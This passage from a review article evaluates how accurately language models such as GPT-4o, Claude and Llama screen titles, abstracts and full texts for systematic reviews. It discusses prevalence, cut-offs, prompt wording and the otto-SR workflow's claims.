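A model with low precision can still save work. GPT-4o left people about 6,400 of the 119,695 records to read, roughly 5%, but missed 26 of the 271 included studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left only about 2,300 but missed 48. GPT-3.5 missed none but left almost 70,000. The Cochrane authors had a precision of 23.5% at this stage, by their published counts, so they read about four full articles for every study they included. With GPT-4o, they would have read 26 for every included study.

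A fixed target for precision is therefore much harder to reach in some reviews than in others. In SESR-Eval, the software engineering benchmark, Huotala and colleagues wanted a model to reach at least 95% sensitivity with about 50% precision. No model met this target on any review except one that contained only relevant records. At the benchmark's prevalence of 12%, a model would need a specificity of 87% to meet it. At a prevalence of 1%, which is more typical of medical reviews, it would need 99%.

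### When almost every excluded record is irrelevant

Prevalence can also make a model's exclusions look safer than they are. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 in a real review of US policies on the opioid crisis by the research organisation RAND. The model recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 records with abstracts, or 96%. People checked the other 1,738 and kept 608 for further review. The team estimated that the exclusions saved about 30 working days, assuming 20 seconds per record.

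Two people checked a random sample of 100 excluded records and found none that should have stayed in. In an earlier pilot, they had found one in 150. The team had decided in advance to accept a "false exclusion rate" (the share of excluded records that were relevant) of up to 10%. The estimate from the final sample was 0%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching almost 4%.

The false exclusion rate divides the missed records by all excluded records, not by all relevant ones, so it is low whenever few records are relevant, whatever the model does. A model that rejected everything, including the 608 records that people later kept, would probably have met the 10% limit too.

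If even 1% of the excluded records were relevant, GPT-4 would have missed 417. Since it found 608, its sensitivity would be 59%. At the upper end of the confidence interval, it would have missed about 1,500 records, and its sensitivity would be 28%. GPT-4 may have done far better, but a sample of 100 is too small to show it. For a sensitivity of 95%, the excluded records could contain no more than 32 relevant ones, or one in 1,300. By the rule of three, people would have to read about 3,900 excluded records and find no relevant ones to support that claim.

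### Choosing a cut-off

In some tests, the model scores each record instead of answering yes or no, and people decide which scores are high enough to pass. Nykvist, Macura and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening*, did this with 11,984 records from a review of charging infrastructure for electric vehicles. One person had screened the records, after a trial round in which three people agreed on 88% of 100 records. The review had not been published, so the models couldn't have learned from the article which studies it included.

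The researchers gave the same prompt to three 2023 versions of GPT and asked for the probability that each record was relevant. The March version of GPT-3.5 could exclude about 1,100 records before it excluded a study that the review ultimately included. The June version could exclude 2,300, and the November version of GPT-4 could exclude 6,700. The table shows how the GPT-4 version performed at different cut-offs.

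| Lowest probability kept | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 55% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 62% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 79% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 97% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 100% | 35% |

When the cut-off rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the model goes from missing one relevant study in 25 to missing half of them. The team could identify the best cut-off only because the review was finished, and acknowledges that it has no reliable way to choose one beforehand. When GPT-4 was judged against the human decisions on titles and abstracts, it made its first false exclusion at a cut-off of only 0.1. Many of the records it rejected were ones people had kept when in doubt and then excluded after reading the full text.

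### Small models and trained classifiers

Some models are small enough to run on a researcher's own computer, which avoids fees and keeps the records in-house. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that runs on OpenAI's servers. Each model rated records from three finished reviews on a scale of 0 to 100, and the team set cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75 in advance. GPT-4o mini took about 42 minutes on the largest review and cost at most $1.93 per review. Gemma took over four hours on the largest review but was free to use.

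That review, on antibiotic-resistant *Acinetobacter* bacteria, had 21,116 records. At a cut-off of 50, GPT-4o mini kept 74.5% of the records that people had kept at the abstract stage and excluded 90.3% of the rest. Gemma kept 89.8% and excluded 79.9%. Llama kept 99.7%, but it excluded only about 13% of the rest at every cut-off, so it saved little work. On the review of vitamin supplements for COVID-19, the same Llama model had the best balance of sensitivity and specificity of the three.

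In each review, at least one model reached 100% sensitivity for the studies that were finally included. The reviews had only 18, 25 and 37 such studies, so the lower confidence bounds are 81%, 86% and 91%. The team also counted unreadable answers as exclusions, but these were at most 0.3% of answers.

In *SESR-Eval*, Huotala and colleagues report worse results for small models. Ministral 8B kept almost every record, relevant or not, and made the correct decision on only 13% of them.

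Classifiers trained on people's screening decisions are an older alternative to language models. In *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and four standard classifiers on six medical datasets. They compared all five with a benchmark for a single human screener (86% sensitivity and 79% specificity). On average, Llama matched the benchmark for sensitivity but fell short on specificity. Three of the classifiers did the opposite, and the fourth, naive Bayes, reached high sensitivity by keeping most records.

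The classifiers were trained on 70% of each dataset, so a team starting a new review would have to screen most of its records before it could use the classifiers this way. They make more sense for updating a review whose criteria haven't changed. Llama met both parts of the human benchmark on only two of the six datasets. One was a drug review whose test portion had 240 records, about six of them relevant. Five of the datasets are public, and the researchers can't rule out that Llama was trained on them.

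In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using four reviews published after their models' training data ended. The Llama and Mistral models averaged 83.6% sensitivity and 36.6% specificity over 12,360 runs with 515 prompts. Many of the prompts were deliberately sparse, so a carefully written one should do better than these averages.

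### Models released in 2026

Newer models aren't clearly better at screening for software engineering reviews. In 2026, Huotala and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran the two cheapest on all 34,528 records of SESR-Eval. Running the other six on every record would have raised the cost to about $6,500, so they tested all eight on a sample of 1,726 records, about 360 of them relevant. The table includes two older models for comparison.

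| Model | Sensitivity | Precision | Relevant records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 64% | 51% | 128 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 42% | 59% | 207 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 57% | 185 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 61% | 200 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42% | 62% | 209 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 60% | 213 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 40% | 58% | 214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 67% | 217 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 75% | 221 |
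| GLM 5.1 | 33% | 71% | 239 |

On average, the new models missed 59% of the relevant records and the seven older ones missed 49%. The new models are mostly stricter rather than worse at telling relevant records from irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.7 kept about 45 irrelevant records and GPT-4o about 220, but their Matthews correlations were almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.44. For a review team, though, the extra strictness is worse because more relevant records are missed.

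The test may understate what the new models can do. It used a prompt from 2025 that didn't tell them to keep doubtful records, and six of the eight models were set to do little reasoning before answering. The team chose that setting because more reasoning had made little difference in its earlier tests.

Fairly recent models have had mixed results on medical reviews. In the stem cell test by Fagerberg and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 93 relevant records. But Huotala and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Behrouzian and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1's sensitivity ranged from 32% to 72% on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews.

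### Why results differ more between reviews than between models

On the full SESR-Eval dataset, the sensitivity of the nine larger models ranged from 42% to 66%. Averaged over those models, sensitivity for individual reviews ranged from 15% to 82%. It was lowest for a review of how software teams build minimum viable products (early versions of a product made to test an idea) and highest for a review of machine learning methods that predict software defects.

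Huotala and colleagues also estimated how the model and the review affect the odds of a correct decision. The worst model's odds were 0.65 times those of the best model. The odds for the other reviews were between 0.002 and 0.15 times those for the easiest review. The review figures exaggerate the differences between reviews because, like accuracy, they depend on prevalence, which ranged from 1% to 100% across reviews.

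The easiest review by this measure was about the quality of code comments. On its full set of records, the models made the correct decision 96% of the time but missed 73% of the relevant records. In the smaller sample they missed none, apparently because it contained only one relevant record. Even so, the reviews do differ, since sensitivity ranged from 15% to 82% and doesn't depend directly on prevalence.

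Differences in how people screened explain some of this. In several SESR-Eval reviews, people kept most of the records at the abstract stage (86% in the MVP review), so the models were probably given a set that someone had already narrowed down. In other reviews, people may have kept doubtful records that a model rejects under the written criteria, as in the study of charging infrastructure.

In the 23 Cochrane reviews, Sanghera and colleagues found that the three researchers tended to do worse on the reviews where the models did worse. Model performance accounted for about 20% of the variation in the researchers' sensitivity and 30% of the variation in their precision. Vague criteria or uninformative abstracts could make some reviews harder for both, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

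### Which criteria cause misses

A record usually has to pass every criterion, so a single wrong judgment can exclude it. The median SESR-Eval review has three inclusion criteria and four or five exclusion criteria. If a model judged each of seven criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would judge all seven correctly for about 70% of relevant records.

Huotala and colleagues looked for difficult criteria by measuring how closely nine models agreed on each one. When models disagree, some of them must be wrong, though they can also agree on a wrong answer. The models agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper was in English (AC1 of 0.91 or higher) and whether it was about the quality of code comments (0.97). They agreed much less (0.26) on whether a paper mentioned prioritising technical debt (the later work created by quick fixes in software) only in an introductory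 statement. Agreement was lowest (0.07) for an inclusion criterion in the MVP review worded as a negative: "Do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs".

Other criteria depend on information the model never received. Several reviews limited inclusion by publication year or journal, which titles and abstracts rarely mention. A person can look these up in the record's bibliographic details, but a model that sees only the title and abstract has to guess or treat the criterion as unmet. Abstracts can also omit relevant content, as with the effort estimation paper whose abstract didn't mention expert judgment.

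To see how much the wording mattered, the team rewrote the criteria of seven reviews that had been difficult for the models. It removed criteria that can't be judged from an abstract, spelled out abbreviations, split up long criteria, reworded negative criteria as positive ones and added definitions from the original reviews. The eight new models had missed 88% of the relevant records sampled from these reviews, and they still missed 83% with the new criteria. Much of the gain came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which missed 74 of the 107 records instead of 95.

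Splitting a criterion sometimes only separated an easy part from a hard one. A review of software prototyping had combined language, peer review and a judgment about a paper's methods in one criterion, and agreement on it was 0.48. After the split, the models agreed perfectly on language, but agreement on methods was 0.42. Clearer wording removes some mistakes but leaves most of the misses in these reviews, probably because the original screeners interpreted their criteria more generously than they wrote them.

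### As good as one person, or as good as two?

The evidence that a model can match a single human screener is fairly strong for medical reviews. Across the 23 Cochrane reviews, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 90.4% and a specificity of 94.9%, against 86.6% and 79.2% for one person in Gartlehner's trial. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* pools results from five clinical questions, and the sensitivities fall in the same range:

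| Model | Pooled sensitivity (95% CI) | Pooled specificity (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% (67% to 94%) | 97% (95% to 98%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% (72% to 96%) | 93% (87% to 96%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% (81% to 98%) | 85% (79% to 89%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% (81% to 98%) | 80% (77% to 83%) |

GPT-4o was less sensitive than Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this test, but more sensitive than both in the Cochrane test. The two tests used different prompts and reviews, so neither ranking reliably predicts how the models will rank on another review.

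A model can match a single human screener and still miss most of the relevant records. Huotala and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 screened as well as Master's students. GPT-4 kept only 42% of the relevant records, and GPT-3.5 kept 18%.

Pairs of human screeners are harder to match. In Gartlehner's trial, they reached 97.5% sensitivity and 68.7% specificity. Only GPT-3.5 exceeded that sensitivity on the full Cochrane set, but it excluded just 41.9% of the irrelevant records. The 2023 version of GPT-4 came close to the pairs on the charging review, with 99% sensitivity and 62% specificity, but at a cut-off that the team identified afterwards. Sciurti and colleagues tested three small models with a cut-off of 50 fixed in advance. A majority vote of the three kept all 80 included studies and excluded 67% to 91% of the irrelevant records. This is about as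 good as the human pairs or better, but with only 80 studies, the true sensitivity could be as low as 95%.

Whether a model should be compared with one human screener or with two depends on its job. Aigner and colleagues suggest using a language model as one of two screeners in reviews where a missed study could change medical practice. In that role, it replaces one person, and someone still reads every record. If the model excludes records that nobody else will read, it has to do as well as the pair it replaces. A few medical reviews suggest that this is possible, but none of the larger models on SESR-Eval came close. The published averages don't show whether a model would do that well on a team's own review.

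## How accurate are models on full texts?

In the few published tests on full articles, recent models have kept between 93% and 100% of the eligible studies. GPT-4 did much worse in 2023. Most of these tests contained at most a few dozen eligible studies, so the true figures could be considerably lower.

### What changes after the abstracts

To apply a criterion, a reviewer may need to know how long researchers followed their patients, or whether they reported results for children separately. These details are often only in the full article's methods section or a table. *Zero-shot interpretable biomedical literature appraisal* compared full texts with titles and abstracts on a related task, judging how well randomised trials were carried out. GPT-4o's judgments had a Matthews correlation of 0.391 with the reference standard when it was given full texts, while the GPT models reached at most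 0.100 with titles and abstracts alone.

A full article usually arrives as a PDF, which mainly records where each character sits on the page. A program has to rebuild the sentences and tables from these positions, and it can mix up columns, scramble a table or find no text at all in a scanned page. Some teams use a standard text-extraction program, while others have a second model convert the PDF first. otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a workflow that uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to convert PDFs to Markdown, a plain-text format that preserves headings and tables. The plugin built by Kataoka's team instead sends the PDF itself to the screening model. If a conversion loses a passage, the screening model still returns a decision, and an "exclude" without an explanation doesn't show that text was missing.

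Unlike in abstract screening, an article wrongly kept at this stage enters the review unless somebody notices during data extraction. Elicit, a company that sells review software, reports 99.5% sensitivity and 70% specificity for its full-text screening. In a typical medical review with 234 full texts, 29 of them eligible, that specificity would leave about 60 ineligible articles among the included studies. Misses also accumulate across the two stages. Elicit reports 97% sensitivity on abstracts, so if both sensitivities held for the same eligible studies, about 96.5% of them would pass both stages.

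Reviewers also record why they excluded each article. A model can give a reason for every decision, and a person can check that reason against the article much faster than they could screen the article from scratch. The reason may still be wrong, and models sometimes invent content.

### GPT-4 in 2023

*Can Large Language Models Replace Humans in the Systematic Review Process* (Khraisha, Put and colleagues, 2023) reports the first broad test of GPT-4 in full-text screening. The test used an unfinished review of parenting among refugees in protracted situations (displacement that lasts for years), so the model couldn't have seen the results in its training data. It covered 300 abstracts and 150 full texts, divided among English journal articles, English grey literature (reports and websites published outside journals) and documents in other languages, including Arabic, French, Italian and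 Urdu.

The team worked in the ChatGPT interface between May and September 2023. A study had to meet four criteria: empirical data, refugee status, parenting behaviour and a protracted refugee situation. The interface's character limit was too low for a whole article, so they pasted in one piece at a time, along with the criterion they were testing. If GPT-4 answered "Include" for any piece, they counted the criterion as met and tested the next one. If it answered "Exclude" for every piece, they excluded the article.

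This procedure can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an article on a criterion. If an article is split into eight pieces and each has a 5% chance of a wrong "Include", the article would wrongly pass about a third of the time. An article can also fail a criterion it meets if the evidence is spread over two pieces that GPT-4 never sees together.

| Full texts | Eligible per ineligible text | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
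|---|---|---|---|---|
| English journal articles | 0.92 | 38% | 69% | 55% |
| English grey literature | 0.11 | 60% | 80% | 78% |
| Other languages | 0.09 | 100% | 95% | 96% |

The paper's discussion gives 69% as GPT-4's accuracy on English journal articles, but that is the specificity. An accuracy of 55% fits the other scores, so GPT-4 was barely better than a coin toss on these articles. The perfect sensitivity for texts in other languages is based on a handful of eligible studies, and only one person had screened those texts.

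Khraisha and colleagues suspected that the higher accuracies came partly from chance agreement in sets where nearly everything was ineligible. Ordinary kappa was 0.07 for the journal articles and 0.24 for the grey literature. An adjusted kappa, meant to correct for the imbalance, was 0.08 and 0.55 respectively. The human reviewers' adjusted kappa with each other was 0.89.

Adjusted kappa fixes chance agreement at 50%, so it equals twice the accuracy minus one. It lowers the scores but doesn't remove the effect of the imbalance between eligible and ineligible texts. About 90% of the grey literature was ineligible, so a screener that excluded all of it would have had an adjusted kappa of about 0.80, well above GPT-4's score.

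The paper's most optimistic result comes from the prompts it calls highly reliable. The team ran each criterion's prompt five times on ten studies. Answers to the prompts for empirical data and refugee status never changed between runs, while the prompt for protracted situations was 70% reliable and the one for parenting 50%. The two unreliable prompts were also the longest, at about 1,600 and 400 words. For full-text decisions from the two reliable prompts alone, adjusted kappa rose to 0.91, and to 0.97 when a false exclusion was weighted 30 times as heavily as a false inclusion. The researchers called this performance "almost perfect".

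That group contained 23 studies, and the published kappas fit only one set of counts, in which GPT-4 kept the one eligible study and wrongly kept one of the other 22. The result shows that GPT-4 could exclude articles that clearly failed an easy criterion, but it provides almost no evidence about the model's sensitivity. The team also did not improve a poor prompt and test it again. The reliable prompts covered different criteria, with exact definitions, whereas the parenting prompt was deliberately open to capture non-traditional ways of raising children.

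### Long documents and usable answers

Many current models can take in a whole article at once, but some open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) can't, or can't on the hardware a research group has. *SciLitBench* tested 22 open-weight models on full papers about automating literature reviews. The longest prompt was just under 80,000 tokens.

Many models failed to give a clear yes or no. Large models with long context windows almost always answered in the required form, but for small models or those with short windows, as few as 40% of answers were usable. The researchers therefore also tried a two-step method, in which one model discussed the paper freely and a second turned the discussion into a yes or no. The table shows F2, which gives sensitivity more weight than precision, for some of the models.

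| Model | One step, basic prompt | Two steps, free discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.65 | 0.28 |

Context length seems to matter more than model size in some of these comparisons. Llama 3 70B, which has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, did far worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a ninth of its size but has a window of 128,000. The larger gpt-oss model did worse than the smaller one, although they were about equally good on abstracts. The team had limited the larger model to 24,000 tokens to fit it on a single graphics card, which probably cut off part of many papers. A review team that runs a model locally could make the same mistake without noticing, because the model still returns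 an answer when an article is cut off.

The prompt also made some difference. Having the model reason through the criteria before deciding raised average F2 from 0.681 to 0.708. Adding a person's reasons and supporting quotations to example papers raised average F2 from 0.551 to 0.633.

The high scores in the table were easy to achieve, because 172 of the 200 hand-labelled papers were eligible. If the test portion had the same proportion, keeping every paper would give an F2 of 0.97. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.98, with perfect sensitivity and 91% precision. When the team applied it to the remaining 812 papers, it excluded 27, which reduced the reading by about 3%. People confirmed 728 of the 785 it kept as eligible. In most reviews, the majority of full texts are ineligible, and these scores can't show how many of those a model would correctly exclude.

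### GPT-5 as a third reviewer

*Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a more typical mix. The three orthopaedic reviews covered shoulder surgery in children whose bones were still growing, elbow fractures in children, and infections at least five years after ankle replacement. Two people independently screened every full text. GPT-5 screened the same articles once, between September and November 2025, using text extracted automatically from the PDFs. The researchers wrote the prompts from the review criteria beforehand and didn't revise them during the test.

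| Review | Full texts | Eligible | Missed by GPT-5 | Wrongly kept by GPT-5 | Sensitivity (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 35 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 100% (66% to 100%) |
| Elbow | 70 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 93.3% (68% to 99.8%) |
| Ankle | 146 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 93.3% (68% to 99.8%) |

Across the three reviews, GPT-5 found 37 of 39 eligible studies (95%, with a lower confidence bound of about 83%). It wrongly kept one of 212 ineligible articles. The test cost $5.71 and took under two hours of computer time.

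A senior author settled every disagreement, both between the two people and between them and GPT-5. If all three agreed, the decision counted as correct without a further check, so errors they shared don't appear in the results. GPT-5 had also chosen the 251 articles by screening 4,353 abstracts, so any eligible study it rejected at that stage was missing from this test.

The published counts also show how useful GPT-5 would have been as a third reviewer. The two people disagreed on seven articles, and GPT-5 matched the senior author's decision on all of them. It also contradicted seven decisions that the two people agreed on, and was right about four. They had wrongly included three of those articles, such as an elbow study with some 19-year-old patients, and had missed an eligible ankle study. A senior reviewer would therefore have had to reread seven extra articles to correct four errors.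 After their own disagreements were settled, the two people had missed one eligible study and included three ineligible ones, while GPT-5 had missed two and included one. Both made too few errors to show which is better.

The reasons GPT-5 gave for its two misses may point to the PDF problem. For the elbow study, the stated reason was a lack of information on the patients' age, the treatments, the outcomes and the study design. An eligible article is unlikely to omit all four, so the extracted text may have been incomplete or empty. For the ankle study, the stated reason was that the article didn't report infections at five years or later in the abstract, methods, results or tables. A damaged table or a misreading could explain this. In either case, a person who saw the reason could check it in the PDF within minutes.

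Open-weight models have produced similar figures. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 kept 93.3% to 100% of the eligible studies at the full-text stage in five reviews. It took roughly 2.3 to 3.6 minutes per document, compared with about 26 seconds for GPT-5. At that speed, the 234 articles of a typical medical review would take 9 to 14 hours, but the model can run unattended.

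### otto-SR: from five reviews to twelve

The most ambitious claims are about otto-SR, a workflow that screens abstracts and full texts, extracts data from the included studies and passes them on for statistical analysis. Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, leads the project. Otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction. The first version of the otto-SR paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, appeared in June 2025.

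On 32,357 citations from five finished reviews, otto-SR reached 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity, while graduate-level researchers reached 81.7% and 98.1%. A decision counted as correct if it matched the one the original review team made after reading the full texts.

The comparison therefore shows that otto-SR reproduced the original teams' decisions better than a new group of people did. It can't show that otto-SR is better than the original teams, because their decisions are the standard and would score 100% by definition. A specificity of 97.9% is also less reassuring on a set this large, because up to about 680 citations could have been wrongly kept. We can't tell how accurate the workflow was on full texts alone, because the reported scores don't separate abstract screening from full-text screening.

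For the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies instead of the original 64. These reviews made up a whole issue of Cochrane's database, with 146,276 citations. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. Under the usual way of calculating quartiles, that range means it missed no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three, so the median is a poor guide to the total. When the team recalculated the main results, two reviews gained a statistically significant finding and one lost one.

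Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a librarian reports speaking to the developers in 2025 but being unable to assess the tool without access. The developers had not released it publicly as of 2026. The page also raises concerns about accuracy, transparency and rigour. Cao also co-authored the survey by Lai and colleagues, which found that evaluations of language models for systematic reviews rarely report safeguards that readers can verify.

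The team's claims have become more modest. In the 2025 abstract, they wrote that language models could "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance", and that the 12 Cochrane reviews took two days instead of about 12 work-years. Cao's conference abstract from May 2026, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, still described the performance as superhuman. A later version of the preprint's abstract drops "superhuman", the two-day figure and the description of the comparison group as a "traditional dual human workflow". It also adds a test of how well otto-SR judges the risk of bias in studies, and states that two people verified the screening and extraction behind the new Cochrane results. The screening scores are unchanged. Because people checked the work, the changed findings don't show what the workflow would conclude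 on its own, and two days can't be the full time needed to finish the reviews.

Cochrane has considered otto-SR for its own trial. In slides published by the National Academies, otto-SR scores 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis, but Laser AI and Nested Knowledge rank as the top tools. The planned trial would compare human-only, partly automated and fully automated work within ongoing Cochrane reviews. This would avoid two weaknesses of the otto-SR tests, because the models couldn't have read the finished reviews and the human results would come from teams doing their normal work.

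## How much does the prompt change the result?

Rewording a prompt can change a model's sensitivity by ten percentage points or more and multiply the number of irrelevant records the model keeps. Most rewordings mainly make the model stricter or more lenient with doubtful records. Some also help it tell relevant records from irrelevant ones, but these often make it stricter too, so a prompt that scores better overall can miss more relevant studies.

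### What the model should do when unsure

Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*, tested several prompts on a review of how people explore networks in virtual and augmented reality. It had 8,323 records, 88 of them relevant. The original prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to discard a record when unsure, and the model missed 16 relevant ones. Its stated reasons suggest that it often understood the abstract but applied the criteria too narrowly. For example, it rejected a paper that displayed gene networks in virtual reality because the paper was more about genomics than network analysis. The team then wrote seven alternatives, including these five:

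| Prompt | Relevant records missed | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original: discard when unsure | 16 | 98 |
| Include when unsure | 8 | 176 |
| Include when unsure, and explain that this is a first filter and misses are worse | 6 | 215 |
| Replace the detailed criteria with an instruction to discard only if certain | 1 | 1,690 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 with three examples: discard when unsure | 7 | 475 |
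| Rewritten by GPT-5 with three examples: include when unsure | 0 | 3,956 |

Reversing the rule for doubtful records halved the misses and added about ten irrelevant records for each relevant one recovered. Explaining the task's purpose recovered two more relevant records and added about 20 irrelevant ones for each. Removing the detailed criteria recovered another five but added almost 300 irrelevant records for each. With the original prompt, 13 models missed between 2 and 32 relevant records and kept between 30 and 386 irrelevant ones. The number of records left to read therefore varied far more between prompts than between models.

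In the test on 23 Cochrane reviews, Sanghera and colleagues used prompts with five levels of encouragement to include a record, from none to extreme. Stronger encouragement generally raised sensitivity and lowered precision. The level that gave the highest average of sensitivity and specificity depended on the model: none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, heavy for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and extreme for GPT-4o.

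### Turning criteria into questions

Homiar and colleagues spent three months rewording the criteria for their review of drugs that act on dopamine. They turned the criteria into eight true-or-false items for GPT-4o, each worded so that "true" was a reason to exclude the record. One of them changed as follows:

- **First wording:** "this study focuses on people with a diagnosis of schizophrenia"
- **Final wording:** "do the participants in this study have an explicit diagnosis of schizophrenia or psychosis?"

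The final version is a direct question about the participants. The word "explicit" discourages the model from inferring a diagnosis, and "psychosis" covers a related condition that the first version left out. The team also named particular drugs in one item and added chronic depression to another. Negatives need care in items like these. The word "not" is missing from the published intermediate version of the item for studies that aren't randomised trials, so the answer would be "true" for exactly the studies the review wanted. The final version restores the word.

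The team started with 45 records and then drew batches of 200 at random from the original search, for a total of 1,045 records. Because relevant records were rare, the team deliberately included 50 of them in the first large batch. The researchers tested each wording on 50 records at a time and kept revising until GPT-4o found every relevant record or further changes no longer helped.

They then tested the final prompt on the other 11,939 records, of which 10,788 had abstracts for GPT-4o to screen. It rejected no study that was included in the final review, either there or in the two later updates. Of the records that people had kept at the abstract stage, it kept 91% there but only 7 of 12 (58%) in the second update. If its true sensitivity had still been 91%, it would do this badly only about once in 450 times. The people screening the update may have been more cautious about excluding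 abstracts, since they excluded all five of the records GPT-4o had rejected after reading the full texts.

The article gives no test scores for the first wording, so it's unclear how much the rewording helped. The researchers estimate that developing the prompt took 30 to 40 hours. For the original search, the prompt would have spared people from screening 8,935 records. At the 15 seconds per record logged in the dementia review, that would save one screener about 37 hours, roughly the time spent developing the prompt. Homiar and colleagues assume two to five minutes per record, which would put the saving at 260 to 650 hours. The prompt is more clearly worthwhile if the team can reuse it for each update.

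### Giving the model more information about the review

*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* provides the broadest comparison of prompts. Adam's team wrote 515 prompts that differed in length, the part of a paper they emphasised, and how much they revealed about the review. They tested each prompt on four reviews with three open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, once using titles and once using abstracts, which made 12,360 runs in total. The reviews were small, with 61 included studies among 702 records. The table shows average results grouped by the information in the prompt.

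| Information about the review | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| That the screening is for a meta-analysis | 87.1% | 26.9% | 24.8% |
| The review's title | 82.9% | 45.9% | 29.4% |
| The inclusion and exclusion criteria | 79.9% | 52.9% | 32.0% |

In the team's statistical model, adding the criteria raised F1 by 8.05 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 4.67, because the language models excluded many more irrelevant records but also some relevant ones. Without any information, they kept 84.5% of the relevant records and 72.4% of the irrelevant ones. With the criteria, they kept 79.9% and 47.1%, so they separated the two groups much better, with a gap of 33 points instead of 12.

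The prompt with the highest sensitivity, 98.8%, contained only "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and instructions on the format of the answer. Its specificity was 8.7%, so a team using it would still have to read more than nine records in ten. Adam and colleagues suggest that short, general prompts may suit early screening, but it is probably better to give the criteria and tell the model to keep doubtful records. In the test by Joos and colleagues, the best prompt of this kind reached 93% sensitivity while keeping under 3% of the irrelevant records.

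The highest F1 came from a prompt to include only records that definitely matched the criteria. With this prompt, the models missed 28% of the relevant records. According to the paper's abstract, such prompts reduce screening by 34.5% to 37.5%, but by the paper's formula, this one would remove 62% to 66% of the records.

*SciLitBench* also found that, across 22 open-weight models, asking whether an abstract met the inclusion criteria raised F2 by 17.0% over a generic question. Making the models also consider reasons for exclusion increased the gain to 28.8%. These gains are consistent with the loss of sensitivity in the 515-prompt study. Only 2.6% of the benchmark's hand-labelled records were relevant, so a model could raise its F2 considerably just by keeping fewer irrelevant ones.

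### One verdict or one question per criterion

A prompt can ask for an overall decision, a separate answer for each criterion, or both. When it asks for both, the answers may conflict. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* reports overall decisions that contradicted the model's answers on the criteria, and recommends sending each criterion separately. Huotala and colleagues point out that a model writes its reply one token at a time. If it gives the overall decision first, its answers on the criteria can't affect that decision.

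They tried asking only about the criteria and leaving the overall decision to a program. For a review with three inclusion criteria (IC) and two exclusion criteria (EC), the rule could be:

(IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)

Under one rule, the model judges each criterion separately, and a record is excluded if it fails any of them. With eight models from 2026, this rule lowered performance slightly, but the researchers revised the instructions at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect. The rule lets people see which criterion excluded a record, and they can later decide to keep records that failed only one criterion without running the model again. However, a single wrong answer is enough to exclude a relevant record.

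In *Human-Comparable Sensitivity of Large Language Models in Identifying Eligible Studies*, Matsui, Utsumi and colleagues (2024) divided the criteria into three layers and sent each as a separate request. The first layer covered study design, the second patients, and the third treatment and control groups. A record that failed one layer didn't go on to the next. GPT-4 wrote the criteria for each layer from the published methods sections, without manual changes, and the prompts told the model to keep a record if the answer was "difficult to determine". The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two of its own reviews of bipolar disorder.

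| Review | Model | Missed, of the records people sent to full text | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light therapy (1,381 records) | GPT-3.5 | 3 of 30 | 70.9% |
| Light therapy (1,381 records) | GPT-4 | 6 of 30 | 99.6% |
| Drug combinations (3,146 records) | GPT-3.5 | 4 of 96 | 11.6% |
| Drug combinations (3,146 records) | GPT-4 | 12 of 96 | 85.5% |

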